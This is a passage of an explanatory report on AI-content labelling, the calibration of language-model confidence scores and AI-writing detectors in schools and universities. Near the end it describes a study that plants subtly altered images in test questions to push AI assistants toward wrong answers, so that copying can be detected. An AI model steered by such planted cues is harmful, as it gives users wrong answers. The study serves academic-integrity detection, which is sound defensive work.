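Höltervennhoff and colleagues had participants judge claims, and their result is more troubling. When AI images were labelled, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, such as a real photo taken out of context. Every AI image in the labelling group had a label, so the effect did not come from unlabelled AI images, which are the main concern about missing labels. Participants in that group who inferred that an unlabelled image was human-made were always right, and the mistake was to infer that the claim was therefore true.

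The researchers offer another possible explanation, that labels lead people to look for AI and distract them from older tricks such as cropping. Designers could tell readers what a missing label means, which might correct a bad inference but would do little for someone who had stopped thinking about miscaptioned photos.

The mislabelling group is weaker evidence than it seems. People in that group believed more of the claims with AI images than people in the labelling group did, and the researchers attributed this to trust in the unlabelled images. But a third of the AI images in the mislabelling group had no label, and labels make people doubt a claim, so belief would have risen even if nobody had inferred anything from a missing label.

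A missing label can reassure only people who expect AI images to be labelled. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a press photo or a close AI imitation of it, and with or without a credit or AI label underneath. They then asked whether the image was AI-generated. Of those who had seen the real photo with no credit, 47.2% said yes. For the AI image, the figures were 45.8% without a label and 51.6% with one. All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, though participants could not answer "unsure".

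Nobody in the unlabelled groups had seen an AI label, so these results don't contradict the implied authenticity effect. But they do show that default trust in unlabelled photos is lower than is often assumed, and that a caption can achieve little when half its audience doesn't register it. Sign-ups for the outlet's newsletter, which the researchers used as a measure of interest, barely changed with the image or the label. People who believed the image was AI-generated were less keen on the newsletter and rated the outlet lower, even when the photo was real. Since the researchers couldn't assign those beliefs at random, some of that gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

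An older experiment described in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also shows that a label's meaning depends on what people believe about the items around it. Participants saw identical human-written Airbnb profiles, and being told that AI had written one reduced their trust only if they thought the set mixed human and AI profiles.

### When a missing label is evidence

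How much should a reader conclude from a missing label? It depends on how common AI images are and how many of them the platform labels. Suppose that a share *a* of images is AI-made, that the platform labels a share *c* of those, and that it never labels a human-made image by mistake. The share of all images that are AI-made but unlabelled is *a*(1 − *c*). The share of all images without a label is everything except the labelled ones, or 1 − *ac*. The chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made is therefore:

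*a*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ac*)

The table gives the result for a feed in which 30% of images are AI-made and one in which 60% are.

| Share of AI images that the platform labels | Chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made, if 30% of images are | The same, if 60% of images are |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 57.4% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 42.9% |
| 90% | 4.1% | 13.0% |

At 10% coverage, a missing label barely lowers the chance that an image is AI-made, from 30% to 27.8%. At 90% coverage, the chance falls to 4%, and a reader can reasonably treat an unlabelled image as probably human-made, at least when the stakes are low. A newspaper picture editor shouldn't accept a 4% risk of printing a fake, and in the feed with more AI images the risk is three times as high at the same coverage.

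The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A missing label multiplies the odds that an image is AI-made by 1 − *c*, whatever the starting odds. If the platform labels half of all AI images, a missing label halves the odds. To interpret a missing label, a reader therefore needs at least a rough idea of *c*, which the label doesn't provide.

This gives a benchmark for the German experiment. Half of the images there involved AI and half of those carried labels, so the chance that an unlabelled image involved AI was one in three, down from one in two. Participants who knew this and had nothing else to go on should have become about 17 percentage points more confident that each unlabelled image did not involve AI. Their ratings rose by about two points on the equivalent scale. They didn't know the proportions, and they could also judge the images by eye, so 17 points is too much to expect. But the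 small rise hardly suggests that people drew a strong conclusion about an image's origin from the missing label.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that labelled images are a fair sample of AI images. People who make harmless pictures with popular tools have little reason to remove a label, while someone faking a bombing has a strong reason to. A platform could label 90% of all AI images but only 10% of deliberate fakes. For a reader looking at a picture of a bombing, the relevant coverage is 10%, so a missing label is almost no evidence that the picture is real. High average coverage could even make things worse, because people who learn from harmless pictures that unlabelled images are usually real may then trust unlabelled fakes.

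False labels also change the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-made. If *a* is the share of images that are AI-made, *c* the share of those that are labelled, and *f* the share of human-made images that are wrongly labelled, the chance is *a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]. In the mislabelling group of Höltervennhoff and colleagues, *a* was a half, *c* two thirds and *f* one third, so one unlabelled image in three was AI-made. Someone in that group who relied on labels alone would have been wrong about an image's origin a third of the time.

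Low coverage may also mean that labelling does more harm than good. Pennycook and colleagues point out that a small increase in belief in many untagged items can outweigh a larger decrease for a few tagged ones. In the German data, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by 0.091 on the 0-to-1 scale, and seeing labels raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. If both effects held at any level of coverage, labelling would raise the average perceived authenticity of AI images whenever the platform labelled fewer than about 17% of them. With the smaller figure of 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, the threshold is about 11%.

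These break-even points are rough, because the spillover is probably weaker when labels are rare and people know it. Still, they suggest that a platform with moderate coverage is unlikely to increase belief in AI images overall. This analysis concerns only whether an image is AI-generated. At any level of coverage, a missing AI label is evidence that a caption is accurate only to the extent that false captions tend to accompany AI images.

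### Separating "not checked" from "nothing found"

A missing label can mean that the platform never checked the content, that it checked and found no sign of AI, or that the check failed because the format was unsupported, the text was too short for the detector or the service timed out. Software often doesn't distinguish between these cases. For example, OpenAI's moderation service returns zeros for categories it didn't check.

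A program can store a status, along with the method and date of the check, instead of a single true-or-false field for "AI-generated". Each status justifies a different conclusion.

| Status | When software should record it | What a reader can conclude about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | No check has run | Nothing beyond how common AI images are |
| Could not be checked | A check started but gave no usable result | Usually nothing, though some causes are suspicious |
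| Checked, nothing found | A check finished without finding signs of AI | AI is less likely, by an amount that depends on the method |
| AI indicated | A check found signs of AI | AI is more likely, again depending on the method |

Suppose that 30 of 100 images are AI-made and the platform checks a random half of the 100 with a detector that catches 80% of AI images and never flags a human-made one. The platform finds and labels 12 AI images, leaving 88 unlabelled, of which 18 (20.5%) are AI-made. If it marked unchecked images separately from those that passed, a reader could see that the chance of an image being AI-made is 30% for the 50 unchecked images and 7.9% for the 38 that passed, rather than 20.5% for all 88.

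"Could not be checked" needs the most care. If the service failed because it was overloaded, the failure isn't evidence of whether the image is AI-made. But if people who make fakes favour formats that the detector can't read, the images in this group are more likely than average to be AI-made. Recording the cause of each failure lets a moderator tell a timeout from a pattern of evasion.

Pennycook and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their second study. Another group saw red "FALSE" stamps on false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true ones, so a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked the headline. The implied truth effect disappeared. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines was 26.9%, slightly below the 29.8% in the control group, and the proportion of people who thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines dropped from 38.3% to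 16.0%.

This is the best evidence that explicit states work, but they have a drawback. Sharing of unstamped true headlines also fell, from about 40% to 35%, even though those headlines were as accurate as the stamped ones and just hadn't been checked. On a real platform, the outlets harmed would probably include small local ones that fact-checkers seldom review.

The "TRUE" stamp is also harder to copy for AI images than it looks. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest "Human-made" as a possible counterpart, but a "TRUE" stamp rests on a fact-checker's evidence, which is much stronger than a detector's failure to find anything. A platform that labeled an image "Human-made" whenever a detector found nothing would be telling all readers what only some of them now infer. A positive label needs positive evidence, such as the Content Credentials required for YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice,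 which Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe. Even that notice depends on the camera's signature being accurate.

A more modest option is to store all the statuses for other programs and moderators, but show the public the reason for a missing label only when they ask. This avoids putting a notice on every holiday photo. It would do little for readers who never ask, so the platform would still have to state prominently that many AI images carry no label.

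### China's three grades

China has written degrees of certainty into the visible label itself. Its labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and, as Pawelczyk and colleagues note, cover text, audio, video and images. Providers of AI tools must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata. The rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China then tell platforms what to display, depending on what they find when someone uploads a file:

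- If the metadata contains the hidden label, the platform tells users that the content is AI-generated.
- If the metadata has no such label but the uploader declares AI use, the platform tells users that the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

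One important advantage of this over a single label is that readers can tell a detector's guess from a generator's own record. A photographer whose work triggers a false alarm is still under suspicion, but the work is not declared AI-generated.

But the grades reflect the type of evidence, not the probability that a video is AI-generated. An uploader who volunteers that a video is AI-generated is usually telling the truth, since the admission rarely helps them, yet the video is graded only "may be". The "confirmed" grade relies on metadata, which people can forge unless a signature protects it. A reader who takes the three grades in the natural way, as a scale of likelihood, could rank an honest admission below a forged metadata tag. Wording that named the source, such as "the uploader says this is AI-generated", would be longer but harder to misread.

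The scheme also has no grade for content that passes the check. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads, so a missing label should mean "checked, nothing found". But users also see no label if the platform skipped the check, or if someone stripped the metadata and the detector missed any remaining signs of AI generation. The rules prohibit removing labels, which should increase coverage among people who follow them.

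None of the experiments above compared the three grades. Lin and Zhang, who collected their data in China in 2024, before the rules took effect, recommend research on graded disclosure. They also propose pairing an AI label with a notice that nobody has independently verified the information. That would address readers' tendency to infer truth from origin more directly than the grades do, since a post marked "suspected" can be accurate and an unmarked one can be false.

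## Confidence scores: what the number measures

When a chatbot puts "85%" beside an answer, the figure could describe several different things, even though it looks more exact than a grade such as "suspected". It may also be badly wrong for a reader's question even if it is accurate for the questions the chatbot's developers tested.

### Calibration depends on the cases tested

A system is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct:

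P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

The confidence score has to match the share of answers that are right at every level of confidence the system uses. For example, 80% of the answers marked 80% should be right, and 60% of those marked 60%.

Calibration is measured over a group of answers, so it depends on which answers are in the group. Suppose a medical chatbot marks 900 answers "80%" and 720 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. Common illnesses account for 600 of these answers, of which 570 (95%) are right. Rare illnesses account for the other 300, of which only 150 (50%) are right. For someone with a rare illness, an answer marked "80%" is as likely to be wrong as right. If a clinic for rare illnesses adopts the chatbot, the same score will be 30 points too high there, even though the software hasn't changed.

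Language models show a similar pattern. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Overall, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. In one set, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had reached, then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the real chance. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where the real chance was 92.0%.

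In people, psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence. A tester can therefore make the same models look overconfident, underconfident or almost perfectly calibrated by choosing the questions. If a test had two 20-year questions for every one-year question, the models' average confidence would be within a point of their average accuracy, even though the two were far apart on each type of question.

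### Good rankings, bad probabilities

Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A system that is right 80% of the time and marks every answer "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but gives no help in deciding which answers to check. Researchers therefore report several measures:

- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers.
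- The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a system that always answers "50%" scores 0.25.
- AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The medical chatbot has a calibration error of zero at its single "80%" level and a Brier score of 0.16. If it marked the common illnesses 95% and the rare ones 50%, its calibration error would still be zero, but its Brier score would improve to 0.115.

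A system can also rank problems well but give very inaccurate probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. The researchers dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly formulated.

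| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, far fewer than the roughly 54 implied by its confidence scores. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if it had answered "50%" every time. The scores still ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUC of 0.714, and the model solved 23.5% of those it had rated at 75% or more, compared with 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician could sensibly use these scores to decide where to start, but would be badly misled by using them to plan a year's work. The ranking result is rough because it rests on only nine successes, some of which shared an argument.

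The model might still be well calibrated on ordinary mathematics. Someone who had seen it assign accurate confidence scores to its homework answers would have had a decent reason to believe its 80% score on an open conjecture, but would have been wrong because open conjectures are a different population from homework problems.

### Four numbers that look alike

A score of 0.9 can come from at least four procedures.

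| Kind of score | How software produces it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw classifier score | The classifier converts its internal values to a number between 0 and 1 | How strongly the input matches a category, on a scale that nobody has checked against outcomes |
| Calibrated probability | Developers compare raw scores with known outcomes and rescale them | How often similar test cases turned out to be positive |
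| Stated confidence | A prompt asks a language model how sure it is | What the model writes when asked |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Software asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | How consistent the model is |

Language models have raw scores too, because they assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read the probabilities of the letters A to D. This works less well if the model reasons in writing first. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of the letter C is high largely because of that sentence.

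Stated confidence is the easiest kind to obtain because it requires no access to the model's internals, but in small models it can be nearly worthless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A measure based on token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models' stated confidence in their own explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

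Stated percentages are also less precise than they look. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the figures that non-reasoning models gave on the age-at-death questions were multiples of five. For reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the share was 61.1%. Their confidence also followed the real chances more closely, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the non-reasoning models.

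Disagreement among a model's answers is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If a model gives five different dates for a battle in five attempts, at least four are wrong. If it gives the same date five times, the date may be correct, or it may be a common mistake the model learned in training.

### How well models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished four-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. A system that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models at the time.

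The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration don't always go together, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, since the top two models' scores were identical to three decimal places. The Brier score also depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it can't cleanly separate them. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which is a more useful finding because it shows that a model with an excellent overall score can still be wrong in a consistent direction.

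One human volunteer also took the benchmark, scoring 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. The best models are perhaps about as good as a careful person at judging their own quiz answers, though this comparison relies on a single volunteer. The results on open conjectures are a reason to doubt that the same holds for research.

### What readers take from a model's wording

Most chatbot users never see a score and judge an answer by its prose. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a model's internal confidence from the confidence it expresses and the confidence readers perceive. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers' confidence in an answer differs from the model's internal confidence.

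In one study, 301 people in the US saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' default explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. They also overestimated the models' accuracy.

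The study's design partly explains the overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants couldn't have known this, and anyone used to better answers would have guessed too high. The design doesn't explain why participants found it so hard to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted answers most when they began "I am sure", less when they began "I am somewhat sure", and least when they began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation. Length therefore works as an unintended and uncalibrated confidence signal.

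The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people judged the answers' reliability considerably better. But on the multiple-choice questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. An accurate expression of uncertainty is most useful to someone who can look the matter up or ask an expert, which participants couldn't do.

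Small changes in the wording of a hedge can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, though most dictionaries would treat "sure" and "confident" as near-synonyms. For "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", the figure was 4%. Someone who is 99% sure is not 100% sure, but readers treated the phrase as close to a retraction. All the reported figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only large differences are informative. Steyvers and colleagues note that the experiment used a simulated trivia task without real model outputs.

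More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but no better at detecting its errors. Coarser "relation-level" marks made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the software had already done the checking.

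One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that if a chatbot was very confident, she assumed it had "double-checked" and she wouldn't need to. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels slightly changed how participants saw an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. This is weak evidence against the labels, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate.

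### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer and a percentage, software can list several possible answers, with a guarantee that the list will include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The usual method is called conformal prediction. To build such a tool for photos of skin conditions, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Take 99 photos with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. For each photo, calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high value means that the model did badly.
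3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new photo, list every diagnosis whose value is no higher than the cut-off.

An easy photo may get one diagnosis and a hard one five, so the length of the list is itself a signal. The guarantee holds on average even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, as long as the new photos come from the same population as the 99 photos.

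That condition brings back the problem of subgroups. If a quarter of patients have dark skin, the lists could include the right diagnosis for 75% of them and 95% of everyone else, and the overall figure would still be 90%. Readers can also misapply the guarantee to the items on a list, for example by wrongly assuming that each of three listed diagnoses has a 30% chance of being right.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with these variable-length lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same coverage. This is good evidence that varying the length helps, but it doesn't show whether a list is better than a single answer with a calibrated probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is "underdefined".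 A doctor who sees "mole or melanoma" needs to know whether the chance of melanoma is 2% or 40%, which the list doesn't include.

### 30% of what?

Even a perfectly calibrated number is ambiguous if readers don't know what it counts. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 750 people in five cities about what that forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on 30% of days that follow conditions like today's. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, and people most often picked the correct reading as the least appropriate. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

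The researchers also describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he said instead that three to five of every ten patients had such problems, they seemed less anxious.

Chatbot users also disagree about what a percentage means. Warren and colleagues showed eight people an answer marked "85%", and they interpreted the number in three main ways: the chance that the answer was correct, the share of the answer that was accurate, and the share that came from the cited source. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common each interpretation is, but the much larger weather survey found similar confusion.

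Familiarity doesn't seem to prevent misreading. Dutch forecasts had included rain probabilities since 1975, and most people in Amsterdam still misread them. But the misreading made little difference to when people would take an umbrella. Those who understood the forecast would take one at a 56% chance of rain on average, and those who thought the number meant the share of the time it would rain would take one at 54%. The stakes would be higher for someone who reads "85%" on a medical answer as "mostly accurate, with a few details wrong" when there is a 15% chance that the whole answer is wrong.

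### Words with numbers beside them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed phrases for probabilities, such as "very likely" for more than 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and give the range of probabilities they thought its authors intended. Only 3.1% of those without the definitions gave a range wholly above 90% for "very likely", compared with 6.0% of those who could open a table of definitions at any time by clicking a button.

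In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues later tested the effect of putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", in 24 countries and 17 languages. Without the numbers, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to a summary from Fordham University. Adding the numbers brought readings closer to the IPCC's definitions in every sample and doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases.

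Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only about 40% of answers matched the definitions even when people had the definitions in front of them. Budescu told them that people may have let their own views about the climate affect their estimates. Expectations also affect how people interpret other forecasts. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes research in which people took a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid.

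The definitions are partly at fault. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting, recommends moving the words' numerical boundaries to fit how people already use them. Boundaries based on American readers' usage matched about 40% of British and Australian readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. A company that plans to have its chatbot use "likely" for anything above 66% could first check how its users interpret the word.

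Programs also misread words that express probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that language models assign these words higher probabilities than people do, with the largest difference for "possible". A model that summarises a cautious report could therefore make it sound less cautious. Passing on the number would avoid this.

### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Organisations sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Across the first four, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in its source. A sentence saying that the figure could be higher or lower reduced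 trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the figure and 0.21 for the source. In the fifth, on the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not detectably affect trust in either.

Publishing an error range seems to do little harm to readers' trust in a figure, but it may not stop them from overinterpreting it. One version of a story about unemployment said that the number of unemployed had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. That range should have given readers much less faith in the 116,000, but their average trust in it barely changed. In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of a range didn't detectably change how uncertain the figure seemed. People noticed that there was a range but apparently paid little attention to its size, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with.

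The word "estimated" had even less effect. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" found the figure no more uncertain than those who saw "116,000". Such a common qualifier is unlikely to convey uncertainty in a chatbot's answer either.

### How likely, and how well supported

Two scores of 80% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one system was right on 8,000 of 10,000 test cases and another on 16 of 20. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 81% for the first system and from about 58% to 92% for the second. The two scores may justify the same odds on a single bet, but a hospital choosing a system should want more tests of the second before relying on its score.

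The IPCC uses two scales. Likelihood terms describe how probable an outcome is, and confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", describe the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. US intelligence analysts also keep the two apart, and under their standards, they should not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst can then write that an attack is unlikely and state separately that this judgment rests on one poor source, which a single low number would not show.

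A range of probabilities doesn't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement among experts. Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II* points out that "between 0.1 and 0.9" could mean that every expert is unsure, or that some experts say 0.1 and others 0.9. In the second case, a reader may want to know what the experts disagree about.

Readers can confuse the two scales even when a report keeps them separate. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) describes eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was called "unlikely" than when it was given "a small probability", although the two phrases convey similar odds and neither describes agreement. Even some IPCC authors treat the two scales as interchangeable.

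AI products use "confidence" to mean likelihood, while the IPCC uses it to mean the strength of the evidence. So a "low confidence" flag on an answer could mean that the answer is probably wrong, or that the developers hardly tested the system on such questions. In the first case the reader should look for another answer, but in the second the answer may be fine and the score unreliable.

### What a score should name

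With each score, designers need to state the event it predicts, the population in which someone checked it, and the evidence from that check. For example, a chatbot that puts "Confidence: 85%" beside an answer about a medicine could instead display: "In March, pharmacists checked 400 answers about adult doses, each of which this version had scored between 80% and 90%. They judged 340 correct."

The wording now defines the event as a pharmacist judging the dose correct, so nobody should think that 85% of the sentences are accurate. A parent asking about a child's dose can see that the test didn't cover it, and all readers can see that the figure is based on 400 cases rather than 20. None of the experiments above tested wording like this on chatbot users, but it follows the advice of Gigerenzer and colleagues to state which class of events a percentage refers to.

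The full description of what a confidence score measures is too long to repeat under every answer. A shorter version could be "85% of adult-dose answers with this score were correct". The date, version and number of cases could be stored in separate fields for other programs and for readers who want them. The IPCC experiments suggest stating the event beside the number, since a table of definitions that people had to click to see helped little.

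Developers without such test results shouldn't show a percentage that looks like a probability. They can still report what they know, for example that the model gave the same answer in nine of ten attempts.

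## From score to flag: thresholds and false alarms in schools and universities

An AI detector gives a school a score for an essay, but the school has to decide whether or not to question the student. The score threshold for flagging an essay determines both the false positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written essays that the software flags. As with gun alerts, a low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are right. With a false positive rate of 1%, the share of flagged essays that AI wrote could be 99%, 62% or lower.

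### How many flags are right

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on the two rates above and on the base rate, which here is the share of submitted essays that AI wrote.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 10% of the essays, the detector flags 800 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 90% of the flags are right. If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the detector flags 160 of the 200 AI essays and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so about 62% of the flags are right and the other 38% fall on students who wrote their own work.

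With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table keeps the detection rate at 80%.

| Essays written by AI | Right flags per 10,000 essays | Wrong flags, if *f* is 1% | Share of flags that are right | The same share, if *f* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% | 89% |
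| 2% | 160 | 98 | 62% | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 99% | 99.9% |

When AI use is rare, reducing false positives improves the accuracy of flags far more than catching more AI text does. If 2% of essays are AI-written, catching all of them would raise the share of flags that are correct from 62% to only 67%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 94%.

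A false-flag rate per essay also understates the risk to a student who submits many essays. Someone who writes 20 essays during a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's and never flag most others.

### How one assumption changes the answer

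The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and one of them, the false positive rate, is sometimes a guess. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, show how much can depend on that guess. They made multiple-choice questions with subtly altered images. The alterations shouldn't affect a student, but they push AI assistants towards a particular wrong answer. A student who copies from an assistant throughout a 20-question assignment will choose many of these planted answers, and that pattern indicates copying.

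How often the test flags honest students depends on how often they would choose each planted answer anyway. Five PhD-level researchers estimated this, and the team used the highest estimate for each question. Based on these figures, the test flags at least 95% of students who copy throughout and fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones. If 1% of students copy, at least 93% of flagged students will have copied.

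The team then replaced the estimates with an assumption that half of all honest students would choose each planted answer. With the same questions and the same assumed amount of cheating, the upper limit on the false positive rate rose to about 2%, and the guaranteed minimum share of correct flags fell from 93% to 32%.

The second assumption is deliberately harsh. Half a class rarely gives the same wrong answer, so 93% is probably closer to the truth. But that figure rests on researchers' opinions about students, and a disciplinary panel that saw only "93%" couldn't know that. The test's accuracy also depends on which assistant a student uses. The team designed the assignment around three assistants, which didn't include GPT-5.4. Catching 95% of students who copied from GPT-5.4 would mean flagging about 26% of honest students, and if 1% of students copied, fewer than 4% of the flags would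 be right.

### Where most flags are right

When AI use is common, a detector's flags are more likely to be correct. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero flagged as probably written mostly by AI. In the cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, an average of 0.8% did.

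These two figures allow a rough check even if the base rate is unknown. If the detector still makes mistakes at the old rate, false alarms account for at most 0.8 of the 56 percentage points, so more than 98% of the flagged applicants submitted a largely AI-written essay. The error rate could be higher if people now write more like chatbots than they did in 2021, but it would have to rise enormously to change the conclusion.

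Such a flag is good evidence about the text but much weaker evidence about what the applicant did. GPTZero's "AI written" category includes text that a person wrote and AI then rewrote, so it covers both an applicant who asked a chatbot to invent a story about public service and one who drafted the essay alone and had a chatbot improve the English. The programme banned both uses, but on a course that allows AI editing, a student who did the second could get the same flag without breaking any rules.

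Software is getting better at telling these cases apart. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to judge separately who came up with a text's ideas and who wrote its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas 97% of the time and about the prose 94% of the time. A university could use this to separate polishing from ghostwriting, but it would still need to check what the course rules allowed.

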